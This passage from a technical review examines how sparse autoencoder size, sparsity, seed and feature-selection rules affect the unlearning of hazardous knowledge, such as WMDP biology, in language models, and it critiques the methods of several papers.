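where $\tilde c_i$ is the contrast rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the selected group. The top feature therefore keeps 1.8% of its activation, a feature halfway down the scale keeps 13.5%, and the last one on the list keeps all of it. This is much gentler than a negative clamp.

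To measure the effect, they compared the model's prediction loss before and after the edit, on the forget set and on the retain set, and took the ratio of the two increases:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 and only prevents division by zero. If the loss rises by 0.9 on the forget set and by 0.2 on the retain set, the selectivity is 4.5. A value of 1 means that the edit does equal harm to both. These are the averages over all layers:

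| Features | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Selectivity roughly doubled in Llama and rose fivefold in GPT-2 Large, but it fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. Most of the gain in GPT-2 Large came between 8K and 16K. GPT-2 Medium lies in between, and its value at 64K is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is ±0.86).

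Part of the trend may come from the number of features suppressed. Suppressing 500 features affects 12% of a 4K dictionary but less than 1% of a 64K one, so the same setting makes a much narrower edit in the larger SAE.

The choice of layer also made a considerable difference, but no pattern, such as middle layers working best, held across the four models. Hatua and colleagues conclude that the layer has to be tuned for each model and application.

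### How much damage the ratio hides

A ratio can be high because the edit does great harm to the forget set or because it does almost no harm to anything. An edit that raised the two losses by 0.03 and 0.005 would have a selectivity of 6, better than the 4.5 in the example above, and the model would have forgotten next to nothing. Hatua and colleagues acknowledge this and also give the separate changes, measured in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

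| Model | Forget set, 4K | Forget set, 64K | Retain set, 4K | Retain set, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +94.3 | +18.3 | +42.1 | +10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +17.5 | +3.4 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | +20.6 | +108.7 | +12.7 | +21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.2 | +132.7 | +3.0 | +23.8 |

In Llama, the largest dictionary gave a more selective edit than the smallest, but it did about eight times as much damage to the retain set. Someone who had to protect the retain set might well prefer the 4K SAE. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each edit until they all damaged the retain set equally, then measure which SAE removed more of the target knowledge.

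The gain in GPT-2 Medium disappears in these figures. The ratio of its median changes is 2.5 at 4K and 2.4 at 64K, whereas the main results, which average the ratios of separate experiments, rise from 2.55 to 3.48. The difference may arise because a few experiments with very small retain-set changes can pull up an average of ratios.

A more serious problem is that some of the damage may not come from suppressing the selected features. After the edit, the model continues from the decoder's output, so it loses the reconstruction error as well as the suppressed features. Both loss changes are relative to the original model, so they include both effects. Hatua and colleagues report no run with the SAE in place and every feature unchanged, so we can't separate the two effects using their figures.

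Reconstruction probably harms the forget set more than the retain set, which would inflate the selectivity ratio, whereas equal harm would pull it towards 1. The SAEs were trained on TOFU's retain90 split, the 90% of the data to keep, and the authors to forget presumably come from the other 10%. An SAE is likely to reconstruct text similar to its training data better than text about authors absent from that data. If reconstruction alone raises the forget loss by 0.6 and the retain loss by 0.15, the selectivity is already 4 before anyone suppresses a feature. An edit that brings the total increases to 0.9 and 0.2 then raises the selectivity only to 4.5.

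Some evidence suggests that this matters. Perplexity here rose by more than 100, even though multiplying features by a number between 0 and 1 is weaker than setting them to zero, which was already too weak in early experiments on hazardous biology. Suppressing up to 500 features could explain some of the increase, as could the narrower subject. In GPT-2 Small, damage to both sets shrank as the dictionary grew, as expected if reconstruction caused most of the damage and larger SAEs reconstructed better. Llama shows the opposite trend, and without the missing control it is impossible to tell whether its larger SAEs found better features or just handled unfamiliar text worse.

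Sparsity may also have changed along with size. For the GPT-2 models, the coefficient of the sparsity penalty is 16 times smaller at 64K than at 4K. For Llama the coefficient is constant, but it multiplies the mean feature activation. If that mean is taken over the whole dictionary, the penalty on each active feature is 16 times smaller in the largest SAE. Hatua and colleagues don't report L0, so an effect of size could partly come from having more features active at once.

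### Overlap between forget and retain features

The explanation that Hatua and colleagues offer is that a larger dictionary separates the two kinds of knowledge better. They test it with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features active on both sets by the number active on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|S_F \cap S_R|}{|S_F \cup S_R|}$$

If features 1 to 4 are active on the forget set and features 3 to 6 on the retain set, the two sets share two of six features, an overlap of 0.33. A lower overlap means the features separate the two sets more cleanly.

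In the main version, they compute this for the 2,048 features with the highest contrast. Between 4K and 64K, the overlap falls from 0.97 to 0.46 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large, while in GPT-2 Small it rises from 0.89 to almost 1. The direction of change is right in all three models, but the amounts match less well. GPT-2 Medium and Large end with nearly the same overlap, but their selectivities are 3.48 and 5.52.

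In Llama, neither version of the overlap measure tracks selectivity across the full range of dictionary sizes. From 4K to 16K, the first version rises from 0.909 to 0.953, meaning slightly worse separation, even though selectivity rises from 3.08 to 4.35. The second version, which counts every feature that ever fires, tracks selectivity better over that range, falling from 0.94 to 0.34. But it then stays almost flat up to 64K while selectivity rises to 6.06.

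The measure is crude because it counts a feature as active if its average activation is above zero. A feature that fires a thousand times more strongly on one author than on the others still counts as shared if it ever fires on the others. The fixed cutoff of 2,048 features also makes dictionary sizes harder to compare, because it covers half of a 4K dictionary but only 3% of a 64K one. Better separation could reasonably explain part of the trend, but five sizes per model are too few to establish this, especially when sparsity may be changing too.

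### Too few features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides separate evidence that a small dictionary produces mixed features. When an SAE has fewer features than there are concepts to represent, and the concepts are correlated, each feature absorbs a little of the concepts that have no feature of their own.

Suppose, for example, that an SAE has one feature for two concepts, biology and virology, with directions at right angles. Virology appears in one of every five cases where biology does, and never without it. Each concept has strength 1 when present. A feature that points exactly along biology makes no error in four cases and a squared error of 1 in the fifth, for an average of 0.20. If its virology component is about a quarter the size of its biology component, the average falls to about 0.15. Training minimises this error, so it favours the mixed feature.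 Chanin and colleagues also found a proportion of about a quarter when they trained an SAE on artificial data of this kind. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature for one acquired a negative component of the other.

One test for hedging in language models adds 64 features to a trained SAE, continues training, and measures how far the old features' directions shift along the new ones, compared with random directions. A large shift suggests that the old features had been carrying parts of concepts that the new features now represent. For Gemma-2-2B, this measure was highest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell sharply in wider SAEs but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested.

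This agrees with the gains Hatua and colleagues found in the larger models, but it doesn't mean the widest SAE is always best, because absorption gets worse with width. A wider dictionary can make each feature purer but less likely to fire on every relevant passage.

### The wrong number of active features

An SAE with enough features can still mix them if too few are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with artificial activations made from five known features, two of which are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, four of its features took on part of the fifth, which tended to fire with them.

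The training objective is again the cause. In a larger test with 50 true features, an average of 11 were active at once, but the SAE could use only five. Its mixed features gave a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true features under the same limit gave 4.88. Mixed features reconstruct better under a tight limit because each can represent several concepts at once. This also undermines the usual practice of judging SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, since a perfect dictionary would score worse than a mixed one whenever the L0 was too low.

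Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but in the artificial data it left many of them intact, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to the correct value of 11 during training found the right features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

Clamping a feature to unlearn one concept can also change others. Suppose that a "virology" feature points along virology plus 0.3 of immunology minus 0.2 of cooking. Clamping it from 3 to −5 adds −8 times that direction to the model's activation. This removes 8 units of virology, as intended, but it also removes 2.4 units of immunology and adds 1.6 units of cooking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such side effects help to explain the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, because they produce combinations that did not occur in the model's training.

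A real model has no known correct L0, so they propose checking the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder feature directions. Features that share unwanted components point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers built on a few features also performed best around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The check is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, and a single L0 may be too high for some features and too low for others.

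Unlearning scores only partly support this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran SAEBench on dozens of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The unlearning scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.308, far below the 0.75 that a model reduced to guessing would get. Among ReLU SAEs with 65,536 features trained on the full data, the score was 0.006 with about 1,900 features active, peaked at 0.188 with 220, and dropped to 0.030 with 107. These scores suggest a best value near 200, but each comes from a single run, and a BatchTopK SAE of the same size did better in single runs with 81 active features (0.168) than with 162 (0.084).

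The lowest scores, from 0.002 to 0.034, come from the three densest settings of the ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features. These scores may reflect SAEBench's selection rule as much as the SAEs. With 1,300 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature fires on about 8% of tokens. The rule's most lenient cutoff is 1%, so it probably excludes most of the useful candidates. The rule also favours wide SAEs, because the same L0 spread over more features makes each one fire less often. In the runs by Ghosh and colleagues with the full data, the wider SAE had the better unlearning score in 9 of 12 matched pairs, which is a second, weak sign that size helps, this time on hazardous biology.

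### Different seeds, different features

Two training runs with the same settings can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

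Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features still had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in an SAE trained with a different seed fired on stray characters inside words. Someone looking for the citation feature would have found it with only one of the two seeds.

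Overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active per token (higher L0), and it rose with longer training. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 reduce mixing, but they also make the result depend more on the seed. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones.

A later study suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it appears from these numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar one in another run. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and had much more effect on the model's predictions. The unstable ones fired less often, and their automatic descriptions mentioned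 word fragments about three times as often as those of the stable features.

The unstable features did not recur individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. For unlearning, it may therefore be safer to suppress a whole group of related features than one or two, because the group is more likely to cover the same region whichever seed the SAE was trained with. Nobody appears to have tested this on a forget set.

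Unstable features may still be important for unlearning despite their small average effect. Gerasimov and colleagues measured that effect on a general collection of tokens, where a feature for culturing viruses would hardly ever fire. Such a feature could matter a great deal on the forget set without visibly changing the average.

### How much training data

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether SAEs need as much training data as is usually used. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with a hundredth of the data. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features recovered 97.9% of the model's loss after 5 million tokens and 98.7% after 500 million.

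The features took much longer to settle, and good reconstruction did not reveal that they were still changing. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B matched the full-data version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. For ReLU, the figures were 28% and 47%. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small-data feature fired on medical words, especially about cancer, while its closest match in the full-data SAE fired on mathematical expressions and code.

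Even these figures may overstate how well features match across SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the two features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Changing the seed as well would probably have lowered the match.

More training data did not reliably improve unlearning. The score rose from 0.043 with 5 million tokens to 0.308 with 500 million for a JumpReLU SAE with 65,536 features, but fell from 0.154 to 0.030 for the sparsest ReLU SAE of the same size. Because changes in training data can move the score this far in either direction, a single good result is weak evidence about the SAE design that produced it.

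In the TOFU experiment, Hatua and colleagues passed the retain split through each SAE eight or ten times, and all their work took 100 hours on one graphics processor. Even if SAE training took all of that time, each of the 440 SAEs got less than 15 minutes on average. Their larger dictionaries may be far from converged, and another run could select quite different features for the same author.

### Evidence for stable features

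A more optimistic account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic, or atomic, features, only a few of which are present in any one text. From this they prove that a well-trained SAE with $m$ features should recover the most common atoms first. Atom $i$ is certain to be recovered if

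$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain it, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. In words, an atom has to be common compared with everything that the dictionary has no room for. The result also requires the right sparsity.

If the theory holds, the features of a small SAE should also appear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard statistical decomposition.

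In the same experiments, one feature in a small SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had separate features for them. A general feature for words beginning with "a" broke up at intermediate sizes but came back at the largest ones. It did not break up when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so the cause seems to have been an L0 that was too low.

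These results are more compatible with the work on seeds than they first appear. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs of equal size, including their rare features. Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary, which according to their theory holds mostly common features, and looked for matches in larger ones. Common features could easily persist from run to run while rarer ones change. Peng and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the seed, and they leave to future work the layer-by-layer activations that unlearning methods edit.

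For a rare subject, the theory is less encouraging than the headline figures. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the proof guarantees recovery of only on the order of 256 atoms from a dictionary of 65,536, although simulations recover far more. Knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus would rank low in general web text. But the ranking depends on the training text, so adding more virology should move the relevant atoms up. The earlier results from SAEs trained on clinical text are consistent with this.

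### Comparing candidates

Since no size or layer has proved best in general, choosing an SAE means testing several on the subject to be removed. The comparison is only informative if it controls for the other things that change along with size:

1. Train each size at several values of L0, including some around 200 for models like Gemma-2-2B, and compare sizes at equal L0. Use training text that includes the subject to forget as well as the related knowledge to keep.
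2. Run every SAE once with no features suppressed, and subtract that damage from the result. Keeping the error term avoids the problem altogether.
3. Adjust the strength of each edit until all candidates do the same harm to the retain set, then compare what they remove.
4. Retrain the best two or three with new seeds and repeat the feature selection from the beginning. The individual features may differ, but the unlearning result should not.
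5. Use separate questions for the final test. The best of several hundred combinations of layer and size will owe some of its score to luck.

The fourth step is difficult with published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Two of its SAEs may therefore agree because they share a starting point, and testing whether an unlearning result holds with a new seed requires training another SAE.

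## Selecting the features to suppress

An SAE's features are not labeled by subject, so anyone who wants to remove virology using an SAE with 16,000 features has to work out which ten or twenty to suppress. Researchers compare how features fire on the forget and retain sets to find those that respond to the subject, then rely on the same features to change the model's answers about it. However, a feature can respond to a subject without affecting the model's answers about it, and vice versa.

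### Three selection rules

SAEBench took its selection rule, a frequency filter, from Farrell and colleagues. If $p_i^F$ is the share of forget-set tokens on which feature $i$ is active, and $p_i^R$ the share of retain-set tokens, the rule is

$$S = \text{the } N \text{ features with the largest } p_i^F \text{ among those with } p_i^R \le \tau$$

A typical value of $\tau$ is 0.01, or 1% of tokens. The rule ignores how strongly a feature fires, though this strength can be informative. For example, Farrell and colleagues studied a feature that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Its highest activation was 10.88 on WMDP biology text but only 2.6 on ordinary web text.

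Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, takes strength into account by averaging the squared activation over each set:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_F[f_i^2]}{\max(\mathbb{E}_R[f_i^2],\,\epsilon)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For biology, the rule keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratio, about 820 of 16,384. It then ranks these by the numerator alone and takes the top 20. This second step removes features whose ratio is high only because they rarely fire at all.

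CRISP, from Ashuach and colleagues, starts with a difference in counts and then applies a ratio:

$$\Delta_i = n_i^F - n_i^R \qquad\qquad \rho_i = \frac{\sum_F f_i}{\sum_R f_i + \epsilon}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which the feature fires, and the sums add up its activations over each set. At each of several layers, the rule takes the $k$ features with the largest difference and drops any with a ratio below 3. In the best settings for biology, $k$ was 30 in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B.

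An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. Each set has 10,000 tokens and each feature always fires at the same strength, so the two ratios, $r_i$ and $\rho_i$, are equal.

| Feature | Forget tokens | Retain tokens | Strength | Mean square, forget set | Count difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus replication | 600 | 20 | 4 | 0.96 | 580 | 30 |
| Infection in general | 1,500 | 300 | 2 | 0.60 | 1,200 | 5 |
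| Layout of scientific papers | 900 | 90 | 1 | 0.09 | 810 | 10 |
| Names of toxins | 80 | 1 | 12 | 1.15 | 79 | 80 |
| Formal writing | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

With $\tau$ at 1% and $N$ at 2, the frequency filter excludes the infection and formal writing features, which fire on more than 100 retain tokens, and selects paper layout and virus replication. If the Guardrails rule keeps the three features with the highest ratios and then takes two, it selects toxins and virus replication. With $k$ at 3, the CRISP rule starts with infection, formal writing and paper layout, then drops formal writing because it fails the ratio test.

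No feature is on all three lists. CRISP's rule misses virus replication, the most obvious target, because formal writing takes one of the $k$ places before the ratio test eliminates it. Raising $k$ to 4 would add virus replication, and raising it to 5 would also add toxins. The choice of cutoffs can therefore affect which features are selected as much as the choice of formula does.

A feature for paper layout appears on two lists because it distinguishes scientific papers from encyclopedia articles. No formula would catch this mistake, but a better retain set can fix it. CRISP compares biology abstracts with other biology abstracts, so the feature would fire about equally on both and fail the ratio test.

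Muhamed and colleagues compared their rule with the frequency filter, using the same kind of clamp for both. Their rule gave 8% lower accuracy on the WMDP biology questions on average, with similar MMLU scores. However, they ran this comparison with 20 and 30 features, and the older method did best with only five in their search for good settings. The difference may be smaller when each rule has its best settings.

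The choice of statistic may not matter much for detection. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which uses SAE features to flag unsafe text, reports highly consistent rankings from four statistics, including the difference in means and mutual information. But this consistency only concerns which features respond to unsafe text, and unlearning also needs features that affect what the model does.

### Does squared activation measure causal influence?

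Muhamed and colleagues argue that the squared activations they use both detect the subject and approximate a feature's causal influence on the output. Their argument relies on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of some data depends on a parameter.

Their first theorem is about the SAE's reconstruction. It treats the model's activation as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising the squared reconstruction error. The parameter is the feature's direction $v_i$. A small change $\delta$ in that direction moves the reconstruction by $f_i\,\delta$, so the direction matters more to the fit when the feature fires strongly. Averaged over the data, the total Fisher information is

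$$\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}_{ii}) = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$$

This formula doesn't use the language model's later layers, its answers, or the direction $v_i$. If someone replaced $v_i$ with a random direction and left the encoder unchanged, the feature would keep the same score.

The fixed noise is also an idealisation. For the actual reconstruction loss, the squared gradient with respect to $v_i$ is $f_i^2\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$. Its average is proportional to the average of $f_i^2$ only if the size of the error is unrelated to how strongly the feature fires, which a small error doesn't guarantee.

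The second theorem makes the step to the model's output by assuming a simple form for it. If someone sets feature $i$ to the value $a$ on input $x$, the output is supposed to follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $b_i(x) + a\,u_i$ and variance $s^2$. This involves several assumptions:

- The output moves in a straight line, in proportion to the feature's activation, at least between zero and its observed value.
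- The shift per unit of activation, $u_i$, is the same in every context and on both sets of text.
- The spread of the output never changes.

The effect of setting the feature to zero, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), is then

$$\text{influence}_i = \frac{\|u_i\|^2}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$$

Under these assumptions, the ratio of a feature's influence on the forget set to its influence on the retain set is exactly $r_i$, because the unknown $\|u_i\|^2$ cancels. This supports the first half of the Guardrails rule but not the second, which ranks features against one another. The rule would rank a feature with a mean square of 4 and $\|u\|^2 = 1$ above one with a mean square of 1 and $\|u\|^2 = 9$, even though the first has less influence. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that activation size alone may not rank different features by influence.

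The assumption of a proportional response also fits poorly with an experiment by Farrell and colleagues. They clamped their natural-selection feature while gemma-2b-it answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The feature fired mainly on option A, the correct answer, to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and clamping it at −5 had very little. Between −10 and −20 the model switched to option C, again with a probability above 0.99, and stronger clamps changed nothing further. The internal scores behind these probabilities could have changed more smoothly, but the theorem concerns the effect of zeroing on the output, and zeroing this strongly active, relevant feature had almost no effect on it.

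Guardrails clamps features to a large negative value $-c$ rather than to zero, which under the theorem's assumptions replaces $f_i^2$ with $(f_i + c)^2$. In the best settings $c$ was 500. An activation of 10 then contributes 260,100 and an activation of 1 contributes 251,001, a difference of less than 4%, whereas with zeroing they would differ by a factor of 100. Once its classifier has flagged a text, Guardrails also clamps the selected features on tokens where they are inactive. Within a flagged text, a feature's influence therefore depends almost entirely on $u_i$, which the rule doesn't measure.

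Squared activation may still be a good way to find features that respond to the forget set, and the comparison with the frequency filter supports this use. The causal argument adds little to that evidence.

### Selection by written label

Another option is to select features by their descriptions. Neuronpedia is a public catalogue of SAE features with automatically written descriptions. Muhamed and colleagues searched it for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 features for each. The descriptions of the biology features mentioned biological processes, cellular functions and genetics. Although this selection used no forget or retain set, they report that the resulting method beat both RMU and the method of Farrell and colleagues.

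The search was for biology as a whole, so the result shows only that the labels were informative enough to find features for a broad subject. It leaves open whether labels can separate dangerous biology from the rest. The tests for side effects couldn't show whether the method made that distinction either, because each test left out the subject that the method was most likely to damage. For biology, Muhamed and colleagues used the same four MMLU subjects as Farrell and colleagues, none of which was biology. For cybersecurity, they replaced computer science with biology.

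Part of the success also comes from tuning the threshold. Guardrails intervenes only if the share of tokens that activate at least one selected feature exceeds a threshold. Normally, the retain set determines this threshold. Without a retain set, Muhamed and colleagues tried nine values from 10% to 90% and reported the best, which was 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. Choosing these values required results on both the questions to forget and the questions to keep, and the best value for one subject could have worked badly on the other. The clamp strength of 500 came from earlier experiments that did use forget and retain data.

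The high threshold for biology also implies that the selected features are much broader than average. The SAE has an average of 59 features active on a token, so a typical feature fires on about 0.4% of tokens, and 20 typical features would together cover at most 7%. A 60% threshold can be useful only if the selected features cover most of the tokens in many biology questions. Features this broad are suited to recognising the subject but not to picking out particular knowledge within it.

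A fairer test of the labels would set the threshold on one group of questions and report results on another. It would also repeat the threshold search with 20 features whose labels are unrelated to biology. If those features did nearly as well, most of the effect would come from the threshold and the clamp.

### Flowers and financial crises

Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. Ashuach and colleagues listed the ten features that ranked highest as biosecurity targets at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 4008 had a label about flowers and their seasonal behaviour, but it also fired on texts about viral replication and genome transcription. Feature 11127 had a label about financial crises, but it fired on reports of poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts.

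Three more of the ten have labels with no obvious link to biosecurity: economic inequality, ongoing processes and commitments, and technical codes or identifiers. Someone choosing by label would have rejected half the list. All ten labels in the corresponding list for Llama 3.1 8B concern infections, immunity or related biology. Either Llama's SAE separates the subject better at the layer examined or its labels are better, and we can't tell which from the lists alone.

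Ashuach and colleagues suggest two explanations for the odd Gemma features. The SAE may have combined several concepts in one feature, or the descriptions may not capture how a feature's activity depends on context. The explanation could well differ between the two cases.

The label for feature 11127 is probably too narrow. The tokens it promotes most include "crisis", "unfolding" and "gestern", the German word for yesterday. A description such as "news of an unfolding emergency" would cover both bank failures and poisonings. Feature 4008 is harder to explain. The tokens it promotes most are fragments of computer code and other odd strings, which have no obvious connection to flowers or viruses. The feature might represent biological cycles, which would connect seasonal flowering with viral replication, but it could equally be a mixture of two unrelated things.

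To tell whether a feature is mislabeled or mixed, one would write a new description based on texts from its whole range of activation, then test it on new texts, including some that almost fit the description. For feature 11127, those would include texts about emergencies that have nothing to do with money and financial news without a crisis. If one coherent description predicts the feature's activity well, the old label was wrong. If the only description that works is a list, such as "flowers or viral replication", the feature itself is mixed.

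Even a perfectly labelled feature can be a bad target for unlearning. For example, suppressing an "unfolding emergency" feature could affect how a model handles ordinary news, even though the feature's meaning is clear. The important criterion is how much a feature contributes to knowledge the model should keep, regardless of whether its meaning is coherent.

CRISP's selection rule can't detect side effects on text about financial crises, because its retain set consists of biology abstracts, which hardly ever mention them. Using these abstracts helps to exclude features that respond to paper layout, but it hides side effects on other subjects. The retain set needs both closely related biology and a broad sample of other text. A researcher could compute the ratio separately for each part and reject any feature that fails on either, so that a large number of biology abstracts doesn't hide a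 problem on news articles.

### Features that detect and features that change the output

Even a correct label describes only the text that activates a feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which clearly affect the model's output. CRISP, which all three also worked on, selects features using only their activations.

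Their scores start from the logit lens, a shortcut that applies the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for each possible next token, directly to a feature's direction $v_i$. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form a list $\ell$. For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and find the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, then

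$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then look at the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

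The vocabulary is very large, so $r/|V|$ is close to zero for any likely token, and the score is roughly the increase in probability. If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

That example resembles a real feature at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. A feature at layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately didn't steer the text towards the concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary".

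Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and features in the layers between scored low on both. A few features scored high on both but steered the model less precisely. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

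Output scores also predicted which features were good for steering. Arad and colleagues counted the tokens from the list $\ell$ in each short generated text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 with all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 with only those whose output score was at least 0.9. Removing features at random had no such effect. The filter helped even within the later layers, so its benefit doesn't come only from favouring late features. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the success measure both use $\ell$.

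A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of a maximum of 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
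| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, which is roughly right relative to the original AxBench results. Relative to their own rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose feature scored too low, while the averages for other methods include them. Output scores help to choose features for steering, but the benefit is smaller than the reported gain.

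Unlearning methods mostly work in the layers where output scores are lowest. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. both clamped features at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, and both reduced accuracy on hazardous questions. A low output score therefore doesn't make a feature useless for unlearning. An edit at layer 3 can affect the answer by changing the input to all later layers, even if the feature doesn't directly promote any particular word. The score also measures the effect of amplifying a feature, whereas unlearning suppresses it. And the answer to a WMDP question is a letter from A to D, which is unlikely to be on a virology feature's list of tokens.

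A feature that only detects the subject can also appear to work because clamping it is so disruptive. In one of two models, Farrell and colleagues got equally good unlearning by pushing activations along random directions whenever the selected features fired. In such a case, the features are useful only for detecting when to intervene.

The principle behind the output score still applies to unlearning, but the test has to match the task. After a statistical rule has produced a shortlist, one could clamp each candidate in turn and measure the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

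$$E_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\,\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\,\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}\,]$$

A high value means that clamping the feature harms answers about the unwanted subject more than answers about subjects the model should retain. Testing each of the roughly 820 features that pass the Guardrails ratio test on 100 questions would require about 82,000 model runs, which is feasible for a small model. Farrell and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test, clamping randomly chosen features that were active on the bat question. Some features had no effect, others caused a lot of unwanted damage, and only the biology-related ones removed the answer with few side effects.

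Such a test needs several versions of each question because the effect of clamping a feature can depend on the order of the answer options. Clamping the natural-selection feature changed the answer in 19 of the 24 possible orders, and for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. The test would also need different questions from those in the final evaluation.

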